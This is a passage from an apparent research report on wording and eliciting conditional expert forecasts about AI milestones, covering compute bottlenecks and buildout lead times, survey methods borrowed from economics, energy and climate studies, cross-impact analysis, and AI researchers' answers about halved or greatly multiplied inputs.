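Here Y is the pace of software progress, L is AI labour and K is computing power. Suppose both inputs start at 1, K stays there, and ρ is −0.2, one of the values Davidson considers. The elasticity of Y with respect to L is then 0.5 for small changes from the starting point. A power law with that exponent would make progress 3.2 times as fast with ten times the labour and 10 times as fast with a hundred times the labour, whereas the formula gives 2.8 times and 6.0 times. Under the formula, no amount of labour can make progress more than 32 times as fast, and that limit falls below 6 times if ρ is −0.4.

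Nobody knows how tight this bottleneck is in practice. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between staff and computing power. This elasticity is above 1 if the two can readily replace each other and 0 if research needs them in fixed proportions. Their basic model gave 2.58. When they measured computing power by how many near-frontier experiments it could run, they got −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

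The data can't settle which model is right, because there are only 27 yearly observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every firm in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. (Cunningham and colleagues quote an estimate that OpenAI's experiments use nine times as much as its final training runs.) But the disagreement shows that a question about a tenfold increase in research computing power must also specify what happens to the size of frontier models. If they stay the same size, researchers can run ten times as many frontier-scale experiments. If they also take ten times as much computing power to train, researchers can run no more than before.

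Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy way to find out what insiders believe. They would ask research managers by what factor progress would increase with twice the researchers and the same computing power, with twice the computing power and the same researchers, and with both doubled. If each input follows its own power law, the third answer should equal the first two multiplied together. A manager who answers 1.2, 1.3 and 1.9 thinks the inputs depend on each other, because 1.9 is more than 1.2 × 1.3, which is 1.56.

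### Tomorrow, or as soon as anyone could build it?

The question must also state what the tenfold change is measured against. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach ten times today's level in about seventeen months. A respondent who reads the condition as "ten times today's level by 2030" may therefore be imagining a slowdown, while one who reads it as "ten times the level otherwise expected in 2030" is imagining a large increase over the current trend.

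Nor could anyone install a tenfold increase overnight. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Epoch AI estimated how long an AI company must wait between planning a project and deploying the result. The wait depends on what the company has to build:

| What the company must do | Investment in computing power | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
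| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

The lead time rises by four to five years as scale grows from $30 million to $300 billion, or four factors of ten, so each tenfold increase adds about a year. On that estimate, the first trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. The estimate is rough. Epoch AI allows that a tenfold increase might add as little as four months, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

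For example, OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing power in September 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. If it had ordered ten times as much for delivery in three years, it would only have stayed roughly on trend, because its baseline would have grown 10.6-fold by then. To have ten times its *baseline* after three years, it would have needed about $1.6 trillion worth, which would have taken longer than three years to build.

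Economic models often represent delays as costs rather than waiting times. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and the economy, makes it expensive to expand computing power quickly. Even so, according to Epoch AI, the optimal choice in the model is to invest $25 trillion in AI at once. The group calls this result dubious, partly because the model doesn't represent the delays very explicitly.

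A feasible tenfold increase takes time, so it doesn't bring near milestones forward. Extra chips that arrive in three years can't affect a milestone two years away, but with g = 1 they bring a milestone ten years away forward by a year, the same as if they arrived tomorrow. Where the driver sets the pace, a delay always reduces the time saved. Doubling the pace today saves five years on a milestone ten years away, but doubling it three years from now saves only three and a half.

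The question should also state how long the change lasts. Suppose a milestone is four years away, g is 1, and developers have ten times the computing power for the first year only. At the end of that year, effective compute is two orders of magnitude short of the milestone, and then the developers lose the extra chips. The milestone still arrives after four years, unless they learned something from a year of larger experiments. If they had kept the chips, it would have arrived after three.

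### What stays fixed, and who gets the chips

A slowdown in the growth of training compute may also slow software progress. Training compute has recently grown by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and software by 1.0. If compute growth halves and software growth doesn't change, a milestone that was three years away at those rates arrives about nine months late. If software growth also halves, because researchers can run fewer experiments, the milestone arrives three years late. Whitfill and colleagues build the second response into their model. They assume that experiments, not researchers, limit software progress, which also rules out AI systems speeding up progress by doing the research themselves.

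Companies can also respond. Epoch AI finds that longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. An expert asked about a nine-month limit could assume either that developers lose that third of compute growth or that they buy more chips to make up for it.

One remedy is to describe an organisation instead of a change. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares hypothetical companies with different workforces, amounts of time and supplies of computing power. The reader can see how the companies differ, so she has to assume less.

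The question must also specify whether one company gets the chips or everyone does. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Ten times as much would have been 100–150% of the world's supply. OpenAI would have had to take nearly every chip from everyone else, which would have slowed its rivals, or the world would have needed about twice as many chips. If a company one order of magnitude behind the leader gets a tenfold increase, it only catches up, and the date when the first company reaches the milestone may not change.

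Baseline growth rates also differ between companies. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates, a tenfold increase in spending takes Anthropic 1.7 years and OpenAI 2.1 years.

### Increases, cuts and the form of the answer

We can't infer an expert's answer about a tenth of the input from her answer about ten times the input. With a fixed requirement and g = 1, the tenfold increase takes a year off the wait and the tenfold cut adds one. If the driver determines the pace of progress and e is 0.3, the increase takes ten years off a twenty-year wait, but the cut adds twenty. Bottlenecks widen the gap between the effects of an increase and a cut. In Davidson's formula with ρ = −0.2, a hundred times the labour makes progress 6 times as fast, while a hundredth of the labour makes it 17 times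 as slow.

A question about a tenfold cut in computing power should state that companies keep the models they have already trained. A company that loses nine-tenths of its chips still has those models, so the loss doesn't immediately set its AI capabilities back by a year. Unless the question says this, some respondents will imagine companies starting over with fewer chips.

The respondent can give her answer as a date, a probability or a pace, and converting one into another takes extra assumptions. Moving her whole probability curve a year earlier might raise the probability of arrival by 2035 by five points if the curve is steep around that year, or by almost nothing if it is flat. To convert a change in pace into a change in date, the reader also needs to know how far away the milestone was.

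The question must also ask for more than a median. Suppose an expert's quartiles are 5, 10 and 30 years from now, and a condition moves her median from 10 years to 9. If she thinks the change saves a fixed amount of time, her upper quartile moves to 29. If she thinks it shortens every time by a tenth, her upper quartile moves to 27. The question should also take the same form for every condition. The AI Futures Project points out that researchers in the 2023 survey of AI researchers gave very different answers when asked for years than when asked for probabilities.

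### A model question

The following wording settles these choices for someone who wants to know how much computing power matters:

> In the baseline, the world's AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year from 1 January 2027. Suppose that at midnight on that date, every organisation's AI computing power changes to M times its baseline level, along with the electricity and buildings to run it, and stays at M times the baseline on every later date. Nobody caused the change, and it is not evidence about anything else. That morning, the world has the same researchers, funding, data, software, trained models and laws as the day before. Afterwards, people respond as you think they would, except that nothing they do alters the path of computing power. They may use the computing power for training, experiments or anything else. For M = 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, in which year, if ever, does the probability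 that machines somewhere can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers reach 25%, 50% and 75%? For each M, what is the probability that this happens by the end of 2035?

Asking for all four values shows the shape of the expert's view as well as its size. These invented medians, in years from the start, show what to look for:

| What the expert seems to believe | 0.1 times | Baseline | 10 times | 100 times |
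|---|---|---|---|---|
| The milestone needs a fixed amount of effective compute (g = 1) | 21 | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| Computing power sets the pace (e = 0.3) | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Something else soon becomes the bottleneck | 40 | 20 | 16 | 15 |
| Some method starts to work between 10 and 100 times | 21 | 20 | 19 | 4 |

If a question asks only about a tenfold change, an expert who expects a fixed requirement and one who expects a breakthrough at larger scales would both answer 19, so their answers would not reveal the disagreement. For a policy question, the writer should replace the midnight change with an announcement on that date and let the chips arrive as fast as people could make and install them.

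## How are conditional estimates elicited from people?

Even a well-worded question can get careless answers. Few people already have in mind a probability for a milestone given some unusual condition, so they usually have to work one out on the spot. An elicitation is the procedure for getting these probabilities from experts, including the order of the questions and the checks on the answers.

### An elicitation from start to finish

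For a single condition, the steps are roughly these:

1. Define the outcome and the condition so exactly that two strangers could later agree on whether each had happened.
2. Try the wording on a few people who think aloud as they answer, and rewrite whatever they misread.
3. Ask for the forecast without the condition.
4. Ask for the forecast if the condition holds, the forecast if it fails, and the probability that it holds.
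5. Ask for the reasons behind the answers.
6. Check whether the answers fit together, and show the expert any that don't.
7. Let her revise any of them, and keep both the old and the new numbers.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its survey of AI researchers, the source of the 2047 date, says the organisers tested their wording by having trial respondents explain aloud, as they took the survey, what they thought each question meant and how they were arriving at an answer. The same method would show how people interpret "ten times the computing power".

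To see how the check works, suppose an expert gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2035. The condition is that some government starts a national AI project by 2030. She thinks there is a 30% chance of that, and she gives the milestone 60% if it happens and 30% if it doesn't. Out of 100 futures, those last three answers come to this:

| | Milestone by 2035 | No milestone by 2035 | Total |
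|---|---|---|---|
| National project | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| No project | 21 | 49 | 70 |
| Total | 39 | 61 | 100 |

Her other three answers imply an overall forecast of 39%, but she said 50%. She could lower the overall forecast to 39%. If she wants to keep 50%, she could raise her forecast without a project from 30% to 46%, or the chance of a project from 30% to 67%. If she changed only her forecast given a project, she would have to raise it from 60% to 97%, because she gives a project only a 30% chance. The interviewer should show her these options and not pick one, since she may have given any of the four numbers carelessly.

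Mismatches like this are common. *Improving the Consistency of Conditional Probability Assessments for Forecasting and Decision Making* (Moskowitz and Sarin, 1983) tested whether people's conditional probabilities followed the rules of probability in several controlled settings, and found frequent violations. People made significantly fewer violations when they had a joint probability table, which splits up the possibilities as the table above does. Their consistency also depended on whether the question went from cause to effect or from effect to cause.

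The law of total probability can only check estimates for conditions that might really occur, because hardly anyone can put a useful probability on a magic change. For magic changes, the interviewer can still look for other contradictions. An expert's answers for an unchanged driver should match her baseline. If her median with ten times the computing power is 2034, her probability of arrival by the end of 2035 under the same condition must be at least 50%.

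### The same person or different groups?

To ask about several values of a driver, such as 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 times the baseline, the interviewer can put all of them to every expert, or divide the experts into groups and give each group one value. Asking every expert about all the values is much more precise if experts disagree more about the date than about how far changing the driver would move it.

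Suppose the experts' median dates have a standard deviation of 20 years, and the shifts they expect from a tenfold increase average 4 years, with a standard deviation of 5. If 100 experts each give a baseline date and a date assuming the tenfold increase, the average shift has a standard error of 5/√100, or half a year. If 50 experts give only the baseline date and 50 others give only the tenfold date, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(20²/50 + 20²/50), or 4 years, which is as large as the effect. Separate groups would need 6,400 experts in total to be as precise as the 100 who gave both dates.

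Using separate groups can also hide disagreement. If half the experts think a change would speed things up and half think it would slow them down, the group averages may be the same, and nobody would know that the experts expected any effect.

On the other hand, someone who sees both questions can guess that the interviewer expects different answers, and may answer accordingly. Her later answers may also stay close to her first. One remedy is to ask everyone about every value, in a random order for each person. Comparing the first answers of people who started with different values then gives some idea of whether seeing the other values made a difference.

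AI Impacts could use separate groups because thousands of researchers took its 2023 survey. The organisers sent most questions to a random 5–50% of respondents, partly to compare different versions of the same question. Three versions of a question about AI causing human extinction or something similar all got medians of 5% or 10%. With thirty specialists in a narrow field, organisers have little choice but to ask the same people repeatedly.

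### Shocks to an imaginary economy

In *Subjective Models of the Macroeconomy* (2021), Andre, Pizzinelli and colleagues asked the same people for estimates twice. Their main survey covered about 2,200 US households and 1,100 experts, mostly academic economists, and follow-up studies brought the totals to about 6,500 and 1,500. Each respondent read short hypothetical scenarios (vignettes) about two of four shocks: a change in the oil price, government spending, income tax or the central bank's interest rate.

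In each vignette, respondents first forecast unemployment and inflation over the next 12 months assuming that, say, the interest rate stayed the same. They then forecast both again assuming it changed unexpectedly. The researchers took the difference between each person's two forecasts as that person's estimate of the effect, so it didn't matter if some people were gloomier about the economy than others. They randomly assigned each respondent a rise or a fall, and the two versions mostly gave similar results after the researchers reversed the signs for the falls.

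The vignettes also state the cause of the change. In one, the oil price rises by $30 because of problems with production technology in the Middle East. In another, the central bank raises its rate from 2.5% to 3% and announces that its view of the economy hasn't changed. Without that announcement, a respondent could take the rise as a sign that the bank expected inflation, and her answer would reflect that news as well as the effect of the rate. In Pearl's terms, the announcement turns an indicative question into an interventional one. It seems to have worked, since Andre and colleagues found that only a very small share of households treated the rise as a response to inflation.

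People disagreed about the direction of the effects. Around seven in ten experts thought that the higher interest rate would reduce inflation, but 57% of households thought it would increase it. On average, experts expected the higher rate to lower inflation by 0.15 percentage points, while households expected it to raise inflation by 0.17. Households expected a new defence programme to lower unemployment by an average of only 0.03 points, because 43% expected lower unemployment and 39% expected higher. If separate groups had made the forecasts with and without the programme, the researchers could have measured only this average effect and would have missed the disagreement.

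To find out why, Andre and colleagues asked 2,126 more households and 375 experts what they had been thinking about. Respondents answered in a text box beneath their forecasts and then ticked items on a list of seven or eight possible mechanisms. Households tended to think of firms raising prices to cover higher borrowing costs. Experts were more likely to think of people and firms spending less, which is the textbook explanation. People who had lived through the 1970s oil crisis were more likely to think of rising costs when they read about oil, and they predicted larger increases in inflation and unemployment.

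In another experiment, the researchers prompted some households to think about demand before answering, and they then predicted lower inflation after a rate rise. So at least some of these forecasts depend on what comes to mind at the time, which is a reason for interviewers to ask for an explanation as well as a number. The survey with a text box for explanations reproduced the main results of the survey without one, so asking for explanations doesn't seem to have distorted the forecasts much.

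In the second round of the main survey, the researchers told respondents to allow for any government or central bank reaction to the shock, but this barely changed the answers either. Respondents may have been allowing for it already, or most of them may have ignored the instruction.

### Research budgets and the cost of reactors

Energy researchers have asked experts how government funding would change the cost of a technology. *Expert Judgments about RD&D and the Future of Nuclear Energy* (Anadón, Bosetti and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 30 American and 30 European specialists in 2010. Each spent two to five hours on an interactive online questionnaire that gave background on budgets and costs and advice on avoiding overconfidence.

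The specialists estimated what it would cost to build several types of reactor in 2030 if public research budgets stayed at $466 million a year in the United States and $800 million in the European Union. They each also recommended a budget, most commonly 2.5 to 3 times the current level, and estimated the costs under that budget. For each cost, they gave a best estimate and a range.

Only 5 of the 60 experts expected that, with current budgets, the best next-generation reactor of 2030 would be cheaper than the standard reactors of 2010. Few thought that the budget they had recommended would change this. The experts wanted the money mainly for safety, waste management and better use of uranium. But the European experts, and about half of the Americans, thought that extra research would make the highest costs for next-generation reactors less likely. Asking only for a best estimate could have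 missed that effect.

The answers are harder to compare because each expert recommended her own budget, so "the recommended budget" was a different condition for different people. If one expert predicts a larger saving than another, she may believe more strongly in research, or she may have asked for more money. Asking everyone about the same multiple of current spending avoids this problem.

In April 2011, 18 of the experts met in Venice for a day and a half. They saw all the answers from the survey, discussed them and could revise their own. Anadón and colleagues ran the survey first so that each expert would answer independently, then used the meeting to encourage experts to reconsider opinions they had become attached to. The meeting came a few weeks after the Fukushima nuclear accident, so an expert who changed her mind in Venice could have been responding to her colleagues or to the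 accident.

*The Future Costs of Nuclear Power Using Multiple Expert Elicitations* (Diaz Anadon, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) combined the results of several such studies. On average, the experts expected a doubling of public research spending to reduce costs by 8%. If costs follow a power law, the elasticity is log(0.92)/log(2), or about −0.12, and a tenfold budget would reduce costs by about 24%. The reduction would probably be smaller, because the experts in the 2010 survey expected diminishing returns above roughly $3 billion a year, and ten times the American budget would have been $4.7 billion.

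The 8% is also small compared with other differences in the data. The gap between an expert's 10th and 90th percentiles averaged 58% of her median. Experts from industry expected costs 32% higher than academics did, and American experts' median was 22% below the Europeans'. If one group had answered for the current budget and another for a doubled budget, a slightly different mix of people in the two groups could easily have outweighed the effect of the extra money. More research spending also did not narrow the experts' ranges in the combined data, which doesn't fit well with the view that it would rule out the highest costs.

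### Ice sheets under two levels of warming

In climate science, the driver is often temperature. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, asked 22 experts how much the loss of ice from Greenland and Antarctica would raise the sea by 2100 under two levels of warming. The combined answers were:

| Warming | Median rise | 95th percentile |
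|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

Three more degrees of warming add 25 cm to the median estimate but 97 cm to the 95th percentile. Someone designing a sea wall cares mostly about the 97 cm increase, and couldn't have worked it out from the medians.

The experts also judged how strongly the processes that drain the ice sheets depend on each other. If rapid ice loss in Greenland tends to accompany rapid loss in West Antarctica, the largest total losses are more likely than if the two were independent.

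### Asking how two quantities move together

Warming can take any value, and asking an expert about each tenth of a degree would take too many questions. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reviews ways to estimate the whole relationship between two quantities from a few answers. The expert first gives a probability distribution for each quantity separately, then answers questions about how the two are linked.

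One way is to ask an expert for a conditional probability. For example, if computing power in 2030 is above her median forecast, what is the chance that AI capability, on some agreed measure, will also be above her median forecast? An answer of 50% means she sees no link, and 100% means she thinks the two will always fall on the same side of their medians. If the two quantities follow a bivariate normal distribution (a two-variable bell curve), an answer of p corresponds to a correlation of sin(π × (p − 0.5)). An answer of 67% therefore implies a correlation of about 0.5, and 80% implies about 0.8.

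Another way is to ask for a conditional quantile. If computing power turns out to be at the 90th percentile of the expert's distribution, at which percentile does she expect capability to be? In the simplest case, the answer follows a straight line:

expected percentile = 0.5 + r × (given percentile − 0.5),

where percentiles run from 0 to 1 and r is the rank correlation, which measures how closely the order of one quantity follows the order of the other. If she says the 70th percentile, r is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The expert has to understand why a strong but imperfect link implies a percentile below the 90th, and not everyone finds this natural.

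People can also estimate the correlation directly. *Assessing Dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six methods in two experiments, and this one did best. Direct estimates were the most accurate, varied least and didn't lead to mathematical contradictions, and participants found them easier than the alternatives. Conditional probabilities came fourth for accuracy, according to Werner and colleagues, and were among the worst for contradictions.

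The participants were business students with some training in statistics, and they judged things like people's heights and weights, or share prices and stock market indices. The ranking of methods may not carry over to AI, because nobody has seen many worlds with different amounts of computing power in the way the students had seen many people of different heights and weights.

Other results are mixed. In one study in the review, 14 experts with statistical training used two versions of a model to assess how sulphur dioxide emissions affect fine particles in Alabama's air. Direct correlations came closest to the data on the first version, and the three most accurate experts had all given direct correlations. But conditional probabilities did better when the researchers averaged the results by method and version. The researchers drew no firm conclusion, because the differences between the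 two versions may have affected the experts' performance. In another study, Revie and colleagues compared five techniques. The most accurate, which also produced no contradictions, was close to asking for a conditional forecast. The expert said how she would revise her estimate of one quantity if a second turned out to be higher, then gave her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the first quantity given an exact value of the second.

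Even an accurate correlation can't represent the view of an expert who thinks that ten times the computing power would do little but a hundred times would make a new method possible. It also doesn't show which quantity causes the other, or whether something else causes both. To learn how a forecast responds to a driver, it seems better to ask for percentiles of the outcome at several stated values of the driver, and to keep correlations for links of secondary interest, like those between ice sheets.

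Experts need more help when the condition is extreme. Werner and colleagues describe a method that Arbenz and Canestraro tried with actuaries, who found it easy. The expert lists the events that could have made the first quantity extreme, then estimates how likely each is to be responsible and how likely the second quantity is to be extreme given each event. Suppose computing power turned out to be a hundred times greater than expected, and the only plausible explanations are a government crash programme (70%) and a breakthrough in chip-making (30%). If the milestone has a 50% chance in the first case and 80% in the second, her forecast is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 59%. A hundredfold change could happen in several ways, none clearly closest to the world as it is, so it helps that the expert states which ones she has in mind and how much weight she gives each.

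An interviewer can ask a person for the same correlation using several methods and average the answers. Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Methods*, found that this can make the person's estimates more accurate. Averaging across people can also improve accuracy, though each additional method or expert helps less than the last.

### Cross-impact analysis

Cross-impact analysis is a method for forecasting a list of events that affect one another, and it began as a game. Gordon (1994) recounts in *Cross-Impact Method* how he and Olaf Helmer devised it in 1966 and turned it into a promotional gift for the centenary of Kaiser Aluminum. Each card described a future event and gave its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to find out whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read how it changed the probabilities of the other events. In 1968, Gordon and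 Hayward programmed a computer to play the game many times and count how often each event occurred.

In the usual modern form, experts give each event an initial probability and then fill in a matrix. Each cell answers the question "if event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?" If the initial probabilities already allow for the other events, the law of total probability limits what can go in a cell. The forecast for n without m, P(n|not m), has to lie between 0 and 1, and putting in those two extremes gives

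(P(n) + P(m) − 1) / P(m) ≤ P(n|m) ≤ P(n) / P(m).

In Gordon's example, event n has a 50% chance and event m has a 60% chance, so P(n|m), the chance of n if m happens, must be between 17% and 83%. An expert who estimates 90% has contradicted herself and must change one of the three numbers. Gordon regards what experts learn from such corrections as one of the main benefits of the method.

These limits still allow many inconsistent estimates. Gordon illustrates the method with five possible developments in the chemical industry, including computer calculations replacing much laboratory work (25%) and the returns on conventional research declining (20%). In his matrix, declining returns raise the chance of computerised research to 50%, while computerised research lowers the chance of declining returns to 5%. Both estimates are within the limits, but they can't both be right. The first implies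 a 10% chance that both events happen (0.2 × 0.5), while the second implies a chance of about 1% (0.25 × 0.05).

The two cells do make sense as statements about causes. Poor returns push companies towards computers, which might then improve the returns. It looks as if the matrix holds answers to the interventional question, while the limits apply to the indicative one. The wording of the question allows either reading. An analyst who multiplied each conditional probability by the probability of its condition, as above, would catch the problem and could then ask the expert which reading she meant.

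Once the matrix is complete, a computer program simulates many futures. In each one, it picks an event at random and uses that event's current probability to determine whether it happens. It then adjusts the odds of each remaining event, meaning the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For example, if m would raise the probability of n from 25% to 60%, the odds of n go from 0.33 to 1.5, so the program multiplies the odds of n by 4.5 whenever m happens. It uses a different multiplier when m doesn't happen. The program repeats these steps until every event is settled, then starts the next future. An event's final probability is the share of futures in which it happens.

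To test a policy or an assumption, the analyst changes one number and runs the simulation again. When Gordon sets the probability of computerised research to 100%, the chance of declining returns falls from 20% to 13%, even though the matrix puts it at 5% if computerised research occurs. The random order in which the program decides events probably explains the difference. In about half of the simulated futures, the program decides whether returns decline before it gets to computerised research, so computerised research has no effect on them, and the average of 20% and 5% is 12.5%. A reader would therefore be wrong to take 13% as the chance of declining returns if computerised research occurs. An analyst can get that conditional forecast from the matrix or by having the program decide computerised research first.

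One application Gordon lists is a 1974 study for the Paris airport authority of events that could affect air traffic up to 1990. Most studies include 10 to 40 events. Ten events require 90 conditional probabilities and forty require 1,560, and Gordon remarks that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". Correlations require half as many answers, because one number covers both directions, and Clemen and Reilly (1999) recommend them partly because they take less effort. Even a complete matrix covers only pairs of events, so it can't record an effect that occurs only when two developments combine, such as cheap chips and a new algorithm that needs them.

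### Does breaking up a judgement improve it?

Cross-impact analysis assumes that people judge conditional probabilities better than overall ones, at least in some applications, and Gordon admits that this is unproved. Two years later, Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher published a test in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996). Graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions. They gave some probabilities directly. For others, they gave probabilities conditional on a related event, and the researchers combined these using the law of total probability. The students answered the questionnaire twice so that the researchers could check how stable their answers were.

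The combined probabilities were more stable than the direct ones, and more accurate on a scoring rule that penalises the square of the error. Kleinmuntz and his colleagues attributed this to combining several numbers, which averages out some of the random error and makes extreme probabilities less common.

How much the averaging helps depends on the condition. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives the random error of a combined estimate from the properties of its parts, and a simple version of the calculation shows the pattern. Let p be the probability of the condition, and let a and b be the forecasts with and without it. If each of these three answers has an independent random error with standard deviation s, the variance of the combined forecast is roughly

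s² × (p² + (1 − p)² + (a − b)²).

Suppose the error s is 10 percentage points for every answer, including a direct forecast. If the condition has an even chance and the two conditional forecasts are 30 points apart, the combined forecast has an error of about 7.7 points, so breaking up the judgement helps. If the forecasts are still 30 points apart but the condition has only a 10% chance, the error is 9.5 points. The gain is small because nearly all the weight falls on one answer. If the condition has an even chance and almost decides the outcome, with forecasts 90 points apart, the error rises to 11.4 points, because judging whether the condition will happen is then just as hard as the original question.

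The experiment tested the overall probabilities, so it doesn't show that the conditional parts were accurate. It is even weaker evidence about the *difference* between them, which measures how far a driver moves a forecast. Averaging two answers reduces random error, but subtracting one from the other increases it. If two conditional forecasts have independent errors that are typically 10 points each, their difference will typically be off by about 14 points.

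However, a single expert's two errors are unlikely to be independent. If she is too optimistic about the milestone in general, she will probably be too optimistic both with and without the condition, and subtracting one estimate from the other removes the error they share. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the error in the difference falls from 14 points to about 6.

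## What do AI researchers say about large changes in inputs?

As of 2026, nobody seems to have asked a large sample of AI researchers about tenfold or hundredfold changes in inputs. The closest evidence comes from people who imagined having half as much of an input, 900 times as much labour, unlimited computing power or much more money. Only some of their answers can be converted into exponents.

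### Half as much over the past decade

AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, reusing most of its questions. The figures below for each input come from its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which drew 738 responses, a 17% response rate, from authors at two leading conferences. For researcher effort, respondents imagined that a field of 1,000 researchers had contained only 500 of the same quality over the past decade, then answered "How much less progress in AI capabilities would you expect to have seen?"

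| Input | What respondents imagined | Median loss of progress | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher effort | Half as much | 25% | 0.42 |
| Funding | Half as much, in universities and companies | 35% | 0.62 |
| Training datasets | Half as much effort to enlarge them and make them available | 50% | 1.0 |
| Algorithms | Half as much progress | 50% | None |
| Computing hardware | Cost fell 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% | None |

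The exponents come from the earlier conversion formula. Algorithms have no exponent because researchers and computing power produce better algorithms, so the question halves a result rather than an input.

The hardware question imagines that the cost of computing fell 5-fold over the decade instead of 20-fold, which is about half the fall when measured in orders of magnitude (0.7 against 1.3). Computing would then have cost the same as it really did at the start of the decade, about twice as much midway and four times as much at the end. The other questions halve the input throughout the decade, so the 60% for hardware and the 25% for researchers don't show that hardware matters more than twice as much.

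The 60% is also surprisingly high. With a 5-fold fall, hardware at the end of the decade would have been as cheap as it really was 54% of the way through. If cheaper hardware had driven all progress, and progress had been steady, the field would have made 46% less progress. A respondent could reach 60% by believing that progress had sped up. Grace and colleagues report that 56% of respondents to the 2022 survey said their own area had advanced faster in the second half of their time in it, while 18% said the first half. But the respondent would still have to attribute all progress to cheaper hardware and none to researchers' independent work.

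The funding answer doesn't fit well with the others either. Funding pays for both researchers and data. If halving it halved both, the medians for those two inputs would imply that about 38% of the progress remained (0.75 × 0.5), but the median answer to the funding question was 65%. Respondents may have expected laboratories to protect their best work, or the mismatch may mean little, because each person saw a random selection of the questions.

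The wording also doesn't specify what stays fixed. If the number of researchers halves but funding stays the same, each remaining researcher has twice as much money for chips and data.

Respondents to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues again expected the largest loss of progress from a smaller fall in the cost of computing. Researcher effort and algorithms mattered least, although algorithms had tied for second place a year earlier. Answers about every input varied widely. Grace and colleagues think the fairly even results across inputs count against the common view that cheap computing is the main driver of progress. That inference is weak because the hardware question used a different kind of cut from the other questions.

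Grace and colleagues also warn that many more people than expected answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question. With any finite exponent, halving an input would still leave some progress. Some people may have reported the progress that would remain instead of the progress lost, writing 75% when they expected to lose 25%. Such errors pull the median towards 50%. If they were common, the true exponent for researcher effort is below 0.42.

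### Nine hundred times the labour

Taken at face value, an exponent of 0.42 means that 900 times as many researchers would make progress about 17 times as fast. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes March 2024 interviews about nearly that case with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They imagined that their company had 30 AI copies of each colleague, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. In this scenario, computing power for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate, and the company had enough extra to run the copies.

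Each researcher first considered a real project that had taken at least a month. The interviewer then asked how long it would take to make 3, 10 or 30 years' worth of normal progress, though not everyone kept to those periods.

| Researcher | Normal progress and time needed | Times as fast | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 in 4–5; 30 in 10 | 1.5 to 3 | 0.06–0.16 |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 | 0.18 |
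| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 in 3–4 | 2.5 to 10 | 0.13–0.34 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 in 1–2 | 3 to 10 | 0.16–0.34 |

Forethought summarises these guesses as 2 to 20 times faster, which gives exponents of about 0.10 to 0.44. (The first researcher's answer for three years is a little below that range.)

The speedup from 900 times the labour grows with time for researchers 1 and 5 and shrinks for researcher 4, so the extra labour does not simply multiply the pace by a fixed amount. In the interviews, one participant expected the readily available improvements to run out unless computing power grew to match, which could explain a shrinking speedup. Another expected a paradigm shift like the invention of the Transformer within 3 to 10 years. Abundant labour would help to exploit it, so the speedup could grow.

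These exponents describe overall progress. The effect on software alone must be larger, because computing power grows no faster in the scenario. At the recent rates given earlier, training compute adds 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and software adds 1.0. Software would have to advance 2.7 times as fast to double the total of 1.7, and about 33 times as fast to multiply it by 20. The exponents for software would be 0.15 to 0.52.

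### Why 900 times the labour isn't 900 times the progress

Most of the five thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main limit. To find out whether a new architecture or training method works, someone has to train a model with it. Faster workers can design the experiment, write the code and analyse the results sooner, but the chips take as long as before to train the model. One researcher said there was already a backlog of experiments.

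If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments, doing everything else 900 times as fast only about doubles the project's speed. If waiting takes 5% of the time, the same speedup makes the project almost 20 times as fast. These two cases happen to match the ends of Forethought's range.

Running smaller experiments is one way to work within the limit. They take little compute, and the main constraint is often the time needed to code them, so extra labour would allow many more. But some methods work only at larger scales. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2.

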